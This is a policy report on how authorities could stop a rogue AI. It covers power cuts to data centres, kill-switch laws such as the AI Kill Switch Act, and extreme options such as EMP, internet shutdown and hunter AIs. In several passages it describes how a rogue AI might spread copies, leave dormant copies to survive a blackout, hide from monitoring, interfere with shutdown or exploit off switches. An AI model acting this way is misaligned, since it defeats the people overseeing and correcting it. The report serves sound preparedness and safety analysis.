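| Getting a willing developer to withdraw a model | Anthropic, June 2026 | 90 minutes |
| Getting a court order against an unwilling operator | No comparable case | Unknown |
| Waiting for generators to use up their stored fuel | Common design values | One to two days |

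Suppose an agent takes as long to trace as OpenAI's agents did and runs at a site with two days of generator fuel. Even if a utility cut the grid supply as soon as somebody traced the agent, the agent would have run for about six days in total. A court order that also covered the generators would remove the last two days, if the operator obeyed it.

### What existing AI laws cover

AI law does little to fill the gap in electricity law. Perez examined forty laws, standards and company policies for AI from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea, Vietnam and international bodies. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop anything, and three of those provide a way to stop a running system.

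- The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or something similar, but no public authority has the power to press it. Separately, the European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to withdraw it, and can fine a provider that fails to comply up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.
- In South Korea, the head of any central government agency can require a developer, provider or user to activate an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient may refuse for good cause. Perez doubts that this would work in a real emergency, because so many agencies share the power and none is set up to use it.
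- Vietnam's law requires developers and providers to respond to a serious incident by fixing, suspending or recalling the system. The authorities can also demand a suspension themselves.

Britain, Canada, India and Australia had no binding AI statute at all in July 2026.

Perez also lists six places where someone could interrupt a running agent: the model, the agent's connections to tools and services, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the computing hardware, and the power supply. No instrument in force covers the servers, the hardware or the power supply.

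The omission of electricity is less serious than it sounds, because cutting the power stops only the machines at that site and can't undo messages the agent has already sent or payments it has already made. A law that can compel the operator to shut a system down may also achieve the same result as a power cut, since the operator can turn its own machines off.

Legal authority may not be the main thing missing. Perez identified 632 incidents in which nobody stopped the system but someone could have with either the legal authority or the technology to do so. Legal authority was missing in 506 of them and technology in 126. Among systems that act with little supervision, however, technology was missing in 30 incidents and legal authority in only 5. Of those 30 incidents, 23 involved vehicles or robots and only 6 involved software agents, which is far too few to tell us what would be missing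 if a rogue AI were running on a server.

### Proposals for a kill switch

Several American proposals would give someone a clearer way to stop an AI system. Colgan and colleagues object that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out that decision.

| Proposal | What would stop | Who could order it | Electricity | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
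| California's S.B. 1047 | Training runs, models and their derivatives under the developer's control | Mainly the developer itself | Not covered | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A running model or access to it | The Secretary of Homeland Security | Not mentioned | Not passed |
| California's executive order of 18 September 2026 | Nothing yet, as a panel will study the idea | Nobody yet | None reported | Order issued |
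| White House accord of 29 September 2026 | Nothing | Nobody | Not covered | Signed, voluntary |
| Perez | An agentic system, at any of the places where someone can halt it | An authority with emergency powers over infrastructure | Included by implication | Academic proposal |

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is the most detailed of these. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill in the House of Representatives in July. It would apply to AI systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power, at market prices for cloud computing. It would cover companies that offered such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. These companies would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts, and shut the system down completely.

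The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these measures after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The definition includes unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. It also includes incidents that have not yet hurt anyone, such as a system interfering with a shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from monitoring, or pursuing a goal its developer and operator did not intend.

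The company would have to obey as soon as practicable, save the model's weights and activity records, and confirm that it had carried out the order, which the government would then verify. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. Disobeying could cost up to $20 million a day.

Colgan and colleagues' criticism is only partly fair to this bill, because the bill does cover carrying out and verifying a software shutdown. But the bill offers no help if that shutdown fails, since it gives the Secretary no power over utilities, colocation operators or backup generators.

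It might not work in the white paper's own scenario either. The mid-sized company that runs the rogue agent would probably not meet the $500 million threshold, and it uses the agent internally rather than offering it to others. The model's developer might meet the threshold but has no control over the agent. However, the duty to maintain a shutdown capability could lead developers to keep some control over the models they license, which would make the scenario less likely.

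The bill's cost threshold could also miss many later systems, because equally capable models keep getting cheaper to train. The bill requires the government to update its definitions every year, so officials could lower the threshold.

### Will any of them become law?

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026) reports that Lieu, newly chosen to chair the House Democratic caucus, wants the bill passed before the current Congress ends in early January. In late November the bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee. If it doesn't pass in time, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

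Its chances may improve in the new Congress. Democrats will hold majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a survey by the law firm Crowell & Moring, finds support for mandatory kill switches in both parties.

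President Trump could still veto a bill, and the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that he has bristled at anything that might hinder the industry. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber. If everyone voted, 259 House Democrats would need 31 Republicans to join them, and 56 Senate Democrats would need 11.

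The accord that Trump signed with six technology executives in September recommends internal controls and outside audits, but Perez finds nothing in it about halting an AI system.

California might move first. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed S.B. 1047, which would have required developers to be able to carry out a full shutdown. According to Perez, the bill would also have extended this duty to the operators of computing clusters, which made it the proposal closest to a facility shutdown. In a new executive order, Newsom asks a panel of experts to draft an AI safety guide and consider a kill switch, according to The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch, and why is it hard to build one for AI systems?* (2026). The panel has no power to shut anything down, but the order suggests that Newsom has become more open to the idea.

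Most of these proposals use "kill switch" loosely. The campaign group ControlAI, which supports the federal bill, describes its own version in *An AI 'Kill Switch'* mainly as a set of procedures for quickly shutting down dangerous development and deployment, rather than a physical switch. This makes sense because a physical switch is of little use unless people have already agreed who may use it and when.

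### Using the grid connection as a safety lever

Governments could also set safety conditions before a data centre connects to the grid. Connection queues are long, so the developer of a large site would probably accept quite demanding terms to get a connection. Governments have much less leverage once the site is running.

The case for such conditions is that it helps to have several protections that fail for different reasons. A safety test may miss a dangerous ability, a company under competitive pressure may ignore its own rules, and smugglers may evade chip controls. Conditions on electricity have weaknesses too, but they could still work if one of the other protections failed.

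Texas Senate Bill 6, passed in 2025, requires new users of 75 MW or more to have equipment that lets the utility cut their supply when the grid is so short of power that it has to disconnect customers. The same equipment could disconnect a data centre where a rogue AI was running. But the law was written for electricity shortages, so Texas would need a new law or a court order to use the equipment this way. Cutting the supply would also leave the site's own generators running. At 1.5 kW per H100, a site could hold almost 50,000 of these chips and still fall below the law's 75 MW threshold.

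The newest federal conditions for data centres are financial. Trump signed a permitting law on 3 December 2026 that makes a data centre's owner or operator responsible for the extra costs of supplying it, even if it stops buying power early, according to *Trump Signed the Permitting Law, So Now Who Pays for Data Center Power?* (2026), an article on the conservative commentary site PJ Media. The law might make utilities slightly less reluctant to disconnect a large customer, because they would be less likely to end up paying for the substation they built for it. It is unclear whether the law applies when the government orders the disconnection.

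Safety conditions could deal with some of the failures that Colgan and colleagues identify. For example, a government could require the operator of a new site to:

- keep someone on duty who can shut down any part of the site at any hour
- know which customer is using which machines
- regularly test a shutdown that includes the generators and batteries
- be able to cut the power to one customer's machines without affecting the others

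All of this would be cheap compared with the tens of billions of dollars that a large AI site costs. Conditions for large new connections would not cover sites that run entirely on their own power plants, and strict conditions might encourage developers to build more of these sites. A government could cover them by attaching the same requirements to building permits or to the air-quality permits for generators. The connection conditions would also not cover ordinary buildings, which can supply enough power for a 12 kW server.

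Shutdown controls could instead be built into the chips. HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong* describes a 2024 proposal by researchers from universities and companies, including OpenAI. Each chip would carry a digital licence that a regulator had to renew periodically and could revoke if a model ran out of control. This would be much more selective than a power cut and would work whatever the source of electricity. It wouldn't help with the millions of chips already in use without such a licence.

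### Who else might use the switch?

A switch that lets the authorities shut down a data centre could also help an attacker. HotHardware warns that shutdown controls in chips would give hackers an attractive target. Remote controls for a site's electricity would be a target too, and an attacker who used them to disconnect many large sites at once could destabilise the grid. A rogue AI might use such controls to turn off the systems that companies and governments were using to fight it.

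Requiring someone at the site to carry out the order would make the grid less exposed to a remote attack, but the response would be slower and would depend on that person being available and willing. This requirement is probably worthwhile for a large site with staff on duty at all hours, since the extra delay would be minutes.

Governments might also misuse the authority to cut power. HotHardware suggests that a reactionary regime could shut down projects it dislikes. The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic in June 2026 shows how hard it can be for outsiders to judge whether a shutdown is justified. The government cited a way around the models' safeguards but, as Perez notes, disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had similar abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. Fable 5 did not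 return worldwide until 1 July, almost three weeks later.

The Kill Switch Act relies mainly on review after the fact to limit misuse. The Secretary must consult two other senior officials before giving an order and report to Congress afterwards, and the company can challenge the order in a federal appeals court. This seems the right approach if speed matters, because a hearing before each shutdown could take longer than the emergency. However, a company wrongly shut down would lose days or weeks of business before a court ruled in its favour.

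Another objection is that legitimate services would stop too. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) argues that interruptions in data centres running important AI systems can put vital national functions at risk. When Anthropic withdrew its models in June, the users who lost access included a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers who were using Mythos 5. A power cut would affect many more people. In the colocation scenario, it would also shut down the servers of every other company in the building, possibly including companies that were trying to defend themselves against the agent.

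Both S.B. 1047 and the Kill Switch Act would require someone to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. Under the federal bill, the Secretary would also have to consider intermediate measures, such as slowing a model down, disabling one of its abilities, or moving essential work to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. These measures work best if people prepare them in advance. A hospital, for example, can't safely learn to work without its AI system in the few minutes before a shutdown.

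## Could cutting power stop an AI that has spread to many places?

Cutting power alone probably would not stop an AI that has spread to many places. It can stop an AI that runs in a few known data centres, but one with many scattered copies could survive unless the power went off almost everywhere. A blackout that wide would do terrible harm to people, and some copies would probably survive it anyway.

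Barnett and colleagues draw a similar distinction. They consider a rogue AI fairly simple, technically, to shut down if it runs only in data centres, but they think it's unclear whether anyone could shut it down once it has spread across personal computers and other ordinary machines. They suggest research into a few last resorts, including switching off parts of the electrical grid.

They also give what they call preliminary ratings of how ready the technology is for different kinds of control. They see no technical barrier to governments monitoring or restricting the chips in a data centre, but they say controls on consumer computers lack even working prototypes.

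### Why copies make such a difference

A business internet connection of 10 gigabits per second could send the 500 GB of weights in a trillion-parameter model in about seven minutes. By comparison, OpenAI took four days to trace the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

Any surviving copy with hardware to run on can make more copies, so the authorities have to stop all of them. Suppose they have a 99% chance of stopping each copy, independently of the others.

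| Number of copies | Chance of stopping every copy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% |

The attempts wouldn't be independent, because one power cut could stop every copy in a building and missing one building could leave dozens running. The 99% figure is also optimistic if nobody knows where the copies are, and Barnett and colleagues warn that tracking down a rogue AI could be effectively impossible.

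Cutting power to the largest sites could still weaken the AI. If every site in Epoch AI's database lost power, the AI would lose the best places to train a successor, although more than half of the world's AI computing capacity would remain. A large model split across many ordinary computers would run slowly, because the machines would have to exchange results over the internet for every token. An AI that lost access to data centres would probably be slower or less capable until it regained access.

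The best time for a power cut is before the AI has spread. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) describes a short period after a highly capable system escapes when it still depends on computers that people can identify and hasn't yet set up alternatives. Later, even a swarm of fairly unsophisticated agents could be hard to eradicate if they ran on enough cloud servers and consumer devices.

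Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that the usual case for an off switch rests on three assumptions: people detect the danger in time, they can trace it to machines within their reach, and they can stop those machines without creating a greater hazard. All three can hold for a single model in a known data centre, but they are doubtful for an AI that has spread, especially the third if the machines share a power supply with hospitals and waterworks.

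### RAND's three extreme options

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, written for RAND, Vermeer (2025) examined three drastic responses. He chose options that might have a worldwide effect and that the United States might be able to carry out alone at short notice. He assumed an extreme case in which a rogue AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and poses an imminent and catastrophic threat to people and to the US government.

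One option is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, which the United States would create by detonating nuclear warheads high above the ground. The pulse would cause sudden high voltages in wires and circuits. The aim is to destroy the electronics the AI runs on, or at least damage enough of them to limit what it can do.

At its strongest, the pulse reaches 50,000 volts per metre. That puts 500 volts across a one-centimetre antenna, which could permanently damage small components attached to it. The field would be much weaker at computers inside buildings. A metal-clad building without windows weakens it about tenfold, which would leave 50 volts across the same antenna. Vermeer thinks large computing facilities may be particularly well shielded, although they would be the main targets.

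Each nuclear detonation produces a strong electromagnetic field over only about 100,000 km², roughly the area of South Korea. Bigger bombs don't solve this, because the field stops getting much stronger above a certain explosive yield. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 detonations, and a tenth of the world's land about 150. The atmosphere would also need time to recover between detonations, and how long is unknown.

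For the plan to make sense, four things would have to be true:

- The pulse does enough damage to the AI's hardware.
- The United States has enough suitable warheads and ways to deliver them.
- The attack harms the AI more than it harms people's ability to fight back.
- Other nuclear powers don't mistake it for a first strike and retaliate.

Vermeer thinks it may be extremely unlikely that all four would hold, especially if the attack had to be worldwide. No one can settle the first point without setting off a real pulse. He also notes that the pulse might disrupt power lines even if it didn't destroy computers directly. So the attack might amount to a blackout that nobody could quickly reverse, with the added risk of nuclear war.

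Governments could also try to shut down the global internet, so that the AI can't copy itself to new machines or coordinate its existing copies. Vermeer considers three parts of the internet that they could target.

| Target | What the authorities would need to control | How the AI might cope |
|---|---|---|
| Routing between networks | Nearly all of the largest network companies, most of them probably outside the United States | Find routes through smaller or private networks |
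| The domain name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses | The 12 organisations that run its central servers, nine of them with headquarters in the United States | Use numerical addresses directly |
| Physical connections | The busiest of more than 1,000 exchange points, plus many of the roughly 600 undersea cables | Use satellites, private cables and connections within each country |

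Vermeer considers the domain name system perhaps the easiest target, but losing it might have little effect on a capable AI. The system exists because people find names easier to remember than numeric addresses, and an AI might not need the names. Many networks also keep their own copies of the address records, so most lookups would continue to work for about a day.

Shutting down the internet would cause severe harm to people, because banks, emergency services, traffic control, industrial equipment and the armed forces all use it, and few are prepared to work without it for long. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. Copies could keep running on the machines they were already on, and people would have to organise the search for them without the internet.

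The remaining option is to use other AI systems against the rogue one. Vermeer describes two kinds. "Digital vermin" would be programs that copy themselves from machine to machine and use up the computing capacity the rogue AI needs. A "hunter/killer AI" would look for the rogue AI on infected machines and remove it.

Both the vermin and the hunter would need advanced hacking abilities. The vermin would also have to adapt quickly enough to survive the rogue AI's attempts to remove them, and they might keep spreading after the crisis. A built-in off switch could prevent that, but the rogue AI might find and use it. The hunter would have to be capable enough to win and still remain under human control, and Vermeer suspects these requirements may conflict. If they do, defenders could end up with a second rogue AI.

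In principle, this option would do the least damage to people. Defenders would also have more computing power, since they could give the hunter entire data centres while the rogue AI had to gather what it could from scattered machines. A wide blackout would remove much of that advantage by shutting down the defenders' data centres too.

Vermeer suggests that governments might combine the options, starting with the AI tools, adding an internet shutdown and keeping the electromagnetic pulse as a last resort. But he concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable against an AI that has spread around the world. He considers the AI tools relatively more promising, though highly speculative. He therefore mainly emphasizes preventing such a crisis and agreeing with other countries beforehand on how to respond.

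His analysis is preliminary and mostly qualitative, so we can't use it to estimate how likely any option is to succeed. It is more convincing as a list of obstacles, because several of them would remain no matter how skilfully a government acted.

### Would switching off the grid work better?

Vermeer did not assess a deliberate shutdown of the electrical grid. He excluded power cuts to data centres because he was looking for options with global reach. He also excluded strikes on power infrastructure because they would be hard to carry out worldwide, but listed them as a subject for future work. He wrote that if the authorities can identify specific targets, other responses, such as cutting power to a cluster of data centres or a region, would probably be better than an electromagnetic pulse.

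Gruetzemacher does include the grid, at the top of a scale with three classes of response.

| Class | What people would shut down or restrict | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most a single data centre | Mostly local |
| 1 | Groups of data centres, networks and robots | Severe, with a risk of broken supply chains |
| 2 | Power and production over a wide area | Catastrophic |

Gruetzemacher considers it nearly certain that a class 2 response would cause catastrophic harm, and he expects disruption to medical care, food and water to affect billions of people. The number of deaths is very hard to estimate because no supply chain has ever failed on this scale. It would depend on how many people lost power, for how long, and in what weather. He notes that losing natural gas supplies could be especially dangerous in cold places in winter.

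Many services would fail one after another. Hospitals can run on generators for a while, but people on medical equipment at home may have only a small battery. Waterworks need electricity to pump and treat water, and food and some medicines spoil without refrigeration. Petrol stations need power to pump fuel, so it would be harder to refuel generators and relief lorries. Most people would find an outage of a few hours a nuisance, but a great many could die if it lasted several weeks.

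Most households would also lose power before the AI did in a grid shutdown, because many data centres have their own generators or power plants. The shutdown wouldn't affect computers in countries that hadn't joined it.

Copies on switched-off machines would survive too, and could start again when the power came back. Gruetzemacher calls removing these copies "threat neutralisation", and warns that lifting containment before they are all gone would bring back the original threat. An AI that expected a shutdown might leave dormant copies on purpose. Investigators would therefore have to find and erase the copies during the blackout, while short of electricity and working communications themselves.

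Gruetzemacher mentions a partial solution, in which the authorities disconnect computer networks after a blackout has stopped the AI and before they restore power. Hospitals and waterworks would have electricity again, though many would have to work without their usual computer systems. Copies of the AI could run again but would struggle to communicate or spread. Nobody has tested this at scale, but it seems far more bearable than a blackout that lasts until somebody has checked every computer.

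A short blackout in one region could be useful if the authorities knew the AI was in that region but not which building it was in. If the AI has spread worldwide, expanding the blackout seems likely to increase the harm to people faster than it increases the chance of stopping the AI.

### What officials found when they practised

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a RAND exercise called "Robot Insurgency". Over two months starting in spring 2025, groups of 11 to 14 people played senior US officials advising the president. About a third of the 50 participants were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts.

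Each exercise had two rounds. In the first, a huge cyberattack hit driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second, set a week later, the participants learned that the attackers were uncontrolled AI agents, which had spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories.

The participants found it very hard to choose a response without knowing who the attacker was, because the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prepare for further Chinese action, for example around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. A rogue AI would require even closer cooperation with China, because both countries would have to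 lock down their networks quickly.

The participants thought some actions made sense whoever was responsible for an attack, including isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure. This is a point in favour of local power cuts, since a government could order them at home before it knew who was behind the attack. But the participants had no list of what to unplug first, and they thought the government had little ability to shut down the affected systems.

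Once they knew that a rogue AI was responsible, all four groups considered international cooperation vital, and they wanted a private channel to China to be set up before a crisis. One group pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised ordinary telecommunications, so governments would need a trusted way to talk to each other and to companies. Many participants thought the AI had spread so far that an effective response might be nearly impossible.

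The exercise's designers decided how far the AI had spread, so this pessimism is no evidence of how likely such a spread is. Each session also lasted only two hours. The exercise is better evidence about preparation, because experienced officials kept asking for plans and tools they didn't think existed.

### Could an AI outlast the people who run the grid?

A rogue AI would need people to keep its computers running, which is one reason for optimism. People operate and repair power stations, deliver their fuel, and make advanced chips in a few very complex factories. An AI that destroyed human society would soon lose its electricity, so it couldn't outlast the people it was fighting.

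Gruetzemacher's framework supports part of this argument. He lists five kinds of infrastructure that an advanced AI would need to operate globally: data centres, networks, robots, factories, and power generation and distribution. People still do much of the work that keeps these running. But he adds that an AI could survive in one area with only some of this infrastructure.

The longer the AI can do without each kind of work, the less this dependence helps people. The times below are rough, and the last two are guesses.

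| If people stopped | What would happen to the AI | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying grid power | Sites without backup would stop | Within minutes |
| Delivering diesel | Generators would run out | One to two days |
| Repairing equipment | Power, cooling and servers would fail bit by bit | Weeks to months |
| Making new chips | The AI couldn't expand or replace failed chips | Several years |

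Controlling chip factories would work slowly against a rogue AI (last row), because an AI with enough working chips could do harm for years without new ones.

People also depend on the same grid, and they can't go without power for nearly as long. A file on a disk can survive months without electricity, but a city that loses running water in an outage is in serious trouble within days. If both sides lost power completely, the AI would stop running but might lose nothing permanently, while people would die. The AI's need for electricity gives people much less leverage if they can't cut off its power without also cutting off their own.

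The argument also assumes people would stop working for the AI. Some might not know they were working for it, and others might do it for money. Barnett and colleagues suggest making this harder with identity checks on financial services and online job platforms, and with public campaigns asking people not to cooperate.

Even people who knew about the danger might hesitate to switch the AI off if they relied on it. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an organisation can have the legal authority and physical access to stop a system but no workable way to manage without it. A hospital or a grid operator could easily be in this position. Independent backup systems and staff who still know how to do the work by hand would make the decision easier.

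Automation could further reduce the AI's dependence on people if robots could run power stations, repair data centres and eventually build more robots. Vermeer's extreme case involves an AI that might survive without human maintainers, and the AI agents in the RAND exercise take over factories, but neither is a forecast. Nobody can say with confidence when machines could do all this work. Repairing one data centre is much easier than running the whole supply chain behind an advanced chip, so an AI might manage without people for a few months well before it could do so indefinitely.

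Gruetzemacher proposes rules to keep AI dependent on humans. Robots would need regular authorisation from systems under human control, and their hardware would enforce this so that software couldn't override it. Large power plants and grids would keep physical shutdown controls that a cyberattack couldn't bypass, and restarting them would require two people on site. These measures would be much easier to design into new equipment than to add to existing machines.

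For now, an AI that plans well has a strong reason not to destroy the society that supplies its power. Its dependence on people also makes it less likely to outlast them. But it could still do enormous harm without causing a collapse, and an AI that planned badly might cause one anyway.

### Making a drastic shutdown easier to survive

Officials may refuse to order a wide shutdown because they expect it to kill people, even when the AI is more dangerous than the shutdown. Gruetzemacher argues that better preparation could change this decision. If a country has reserves of food and medicine, and power systems that recover quickly, a shutdown would do less harm, so leaders would have less reason to delay.

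A simple inequality shows how this works. A shutdown is worth ordering if:

p × s × H > C

Here p is the probability that the AI will cause a catastrophe if nobody acts, s is the chance that the shutdown prevents it, H is the harm from the catastrophe, and C is the harm from the shutdown.

Suppose the catastrophe would kill 100 million people, the shutdown would kill one million (C), and it would have a 50% chance of working (s). Leaders should then act if they think the probability of catastrophe is above 2%. If preparation cut deaths from the shutdown to 100,000, the threshold would fall to 0.2%. If the original shutdown had only a 5% chance of working, the threshold would rise to 20%. These numbers are invented, but they show how much the decision depends on both C and s. Against an AI that has spread widely, s could be very low, and stockpiling food wouldn't raise it.

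With a lower threshold, leaders would sometimes shut down the power over a false alarm. A hostile government or an AI might also fake evidence to provoke a shutdown. Gruetzemacher would require extremely high confidence before anyone shut down the grid, but he accepts that leaders may not be able to reach it quickly.

Gruetzemacher considers food the easiest place to start, because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a catastrophe. He says no country has acted on their findings. Medicine and backup power should also be priorities. Such reserves would help after a severe storm, a war or an ordinary cyberattack too, so they are worth considering even for people who think a rogue AI is implausible. He expects building them to be politically easier than slowing AI development.

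In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) similarly argue that the United States should prioritize avoiding a strategic disaster, whatever course AI development takes, and keep as many options open as possible.

Better protection of computers and infrastructure could also stop some attacks before anyone needed to consider a blackout. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that defences strong enough to stop a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) would also stop people from misusing one. As the title suggests, defences that strong would be very hard to build.

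Gruetzemacher also hopes that preparation would deter a rogue AI, because a shutdown that people can survive is a more believable threat. The threat might deter a system that weighs its chances and expects to lose, but it could also lead such a system to hide longer and spread further before acting.

### An internationally agreed off switch

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) of MIRI want governments to prepare at an earlier stage. They propose an international "Off Switch" for AI. The term refers to the technical, legal and institutional systems that would let countries stop dangerous AI development and deployment together, not to an electrical switch.

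Using the switch would begin a worldwide moratorium on frontier AI that would last until researchers had good reason to believe they could continue safely. Barnett and Scher call this a "Halt" and think it might last decades.

Most of the measures concern chips and model weights rather than electricity. In related work on technical requirements, Barnett and colleagues list measures such as tracking chip shipments, moving AI chips into a small number of registered data centres, inspecting those sites, and protecting the weights of dangerous models from theft or release. If these measures worked, a future rogue AI would be much more likely to be in a known data centre, where a power cut could stop it.

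Barnett and Scher compare the off switch with three other paths: a US government project to build advanced AI first, light regulation much like today's, and a standoff in which countries threaten to sabotage each other's projects. They rate the risk of losing control as low with an off switch and a halt, medium in the standoff, and high with the US project or light regulation. These ratings are their judgements and depend heavily on MIRI's view that AI will probably cause a catastrophe unless governments change course, which many researchers don't share.

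But part of the case for an off switch doesn't depend on that view. Barnett and Scher argue that countries should be able to stop AI development together if they ever decide to, just as a factory should have an emergency stop even if its owner never expects to use it. The same monitoring could also help against terrorism and other misuse.

Barnett and colleagues accept that the plan would be difficult to carry out, would delay some of AI's benefits and is not a complete strategy. Rival governments would have to let others verify what they were doing, and any large country that stayed out could become a refuge for banned work. Barnett and colleagues also acknowledge that such measures would greatly expand governments' international authority over AI. A body able to stop AI everywhere would need strong limits on when it could do so.

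Barnett and colleagues worry that world leaders may not act until AI has done substantial harm. Governments would then have to deal with the emergency before setting up worldwide monitoring. By then, the weights of dangerous models might be on computers that no inspector knew about.
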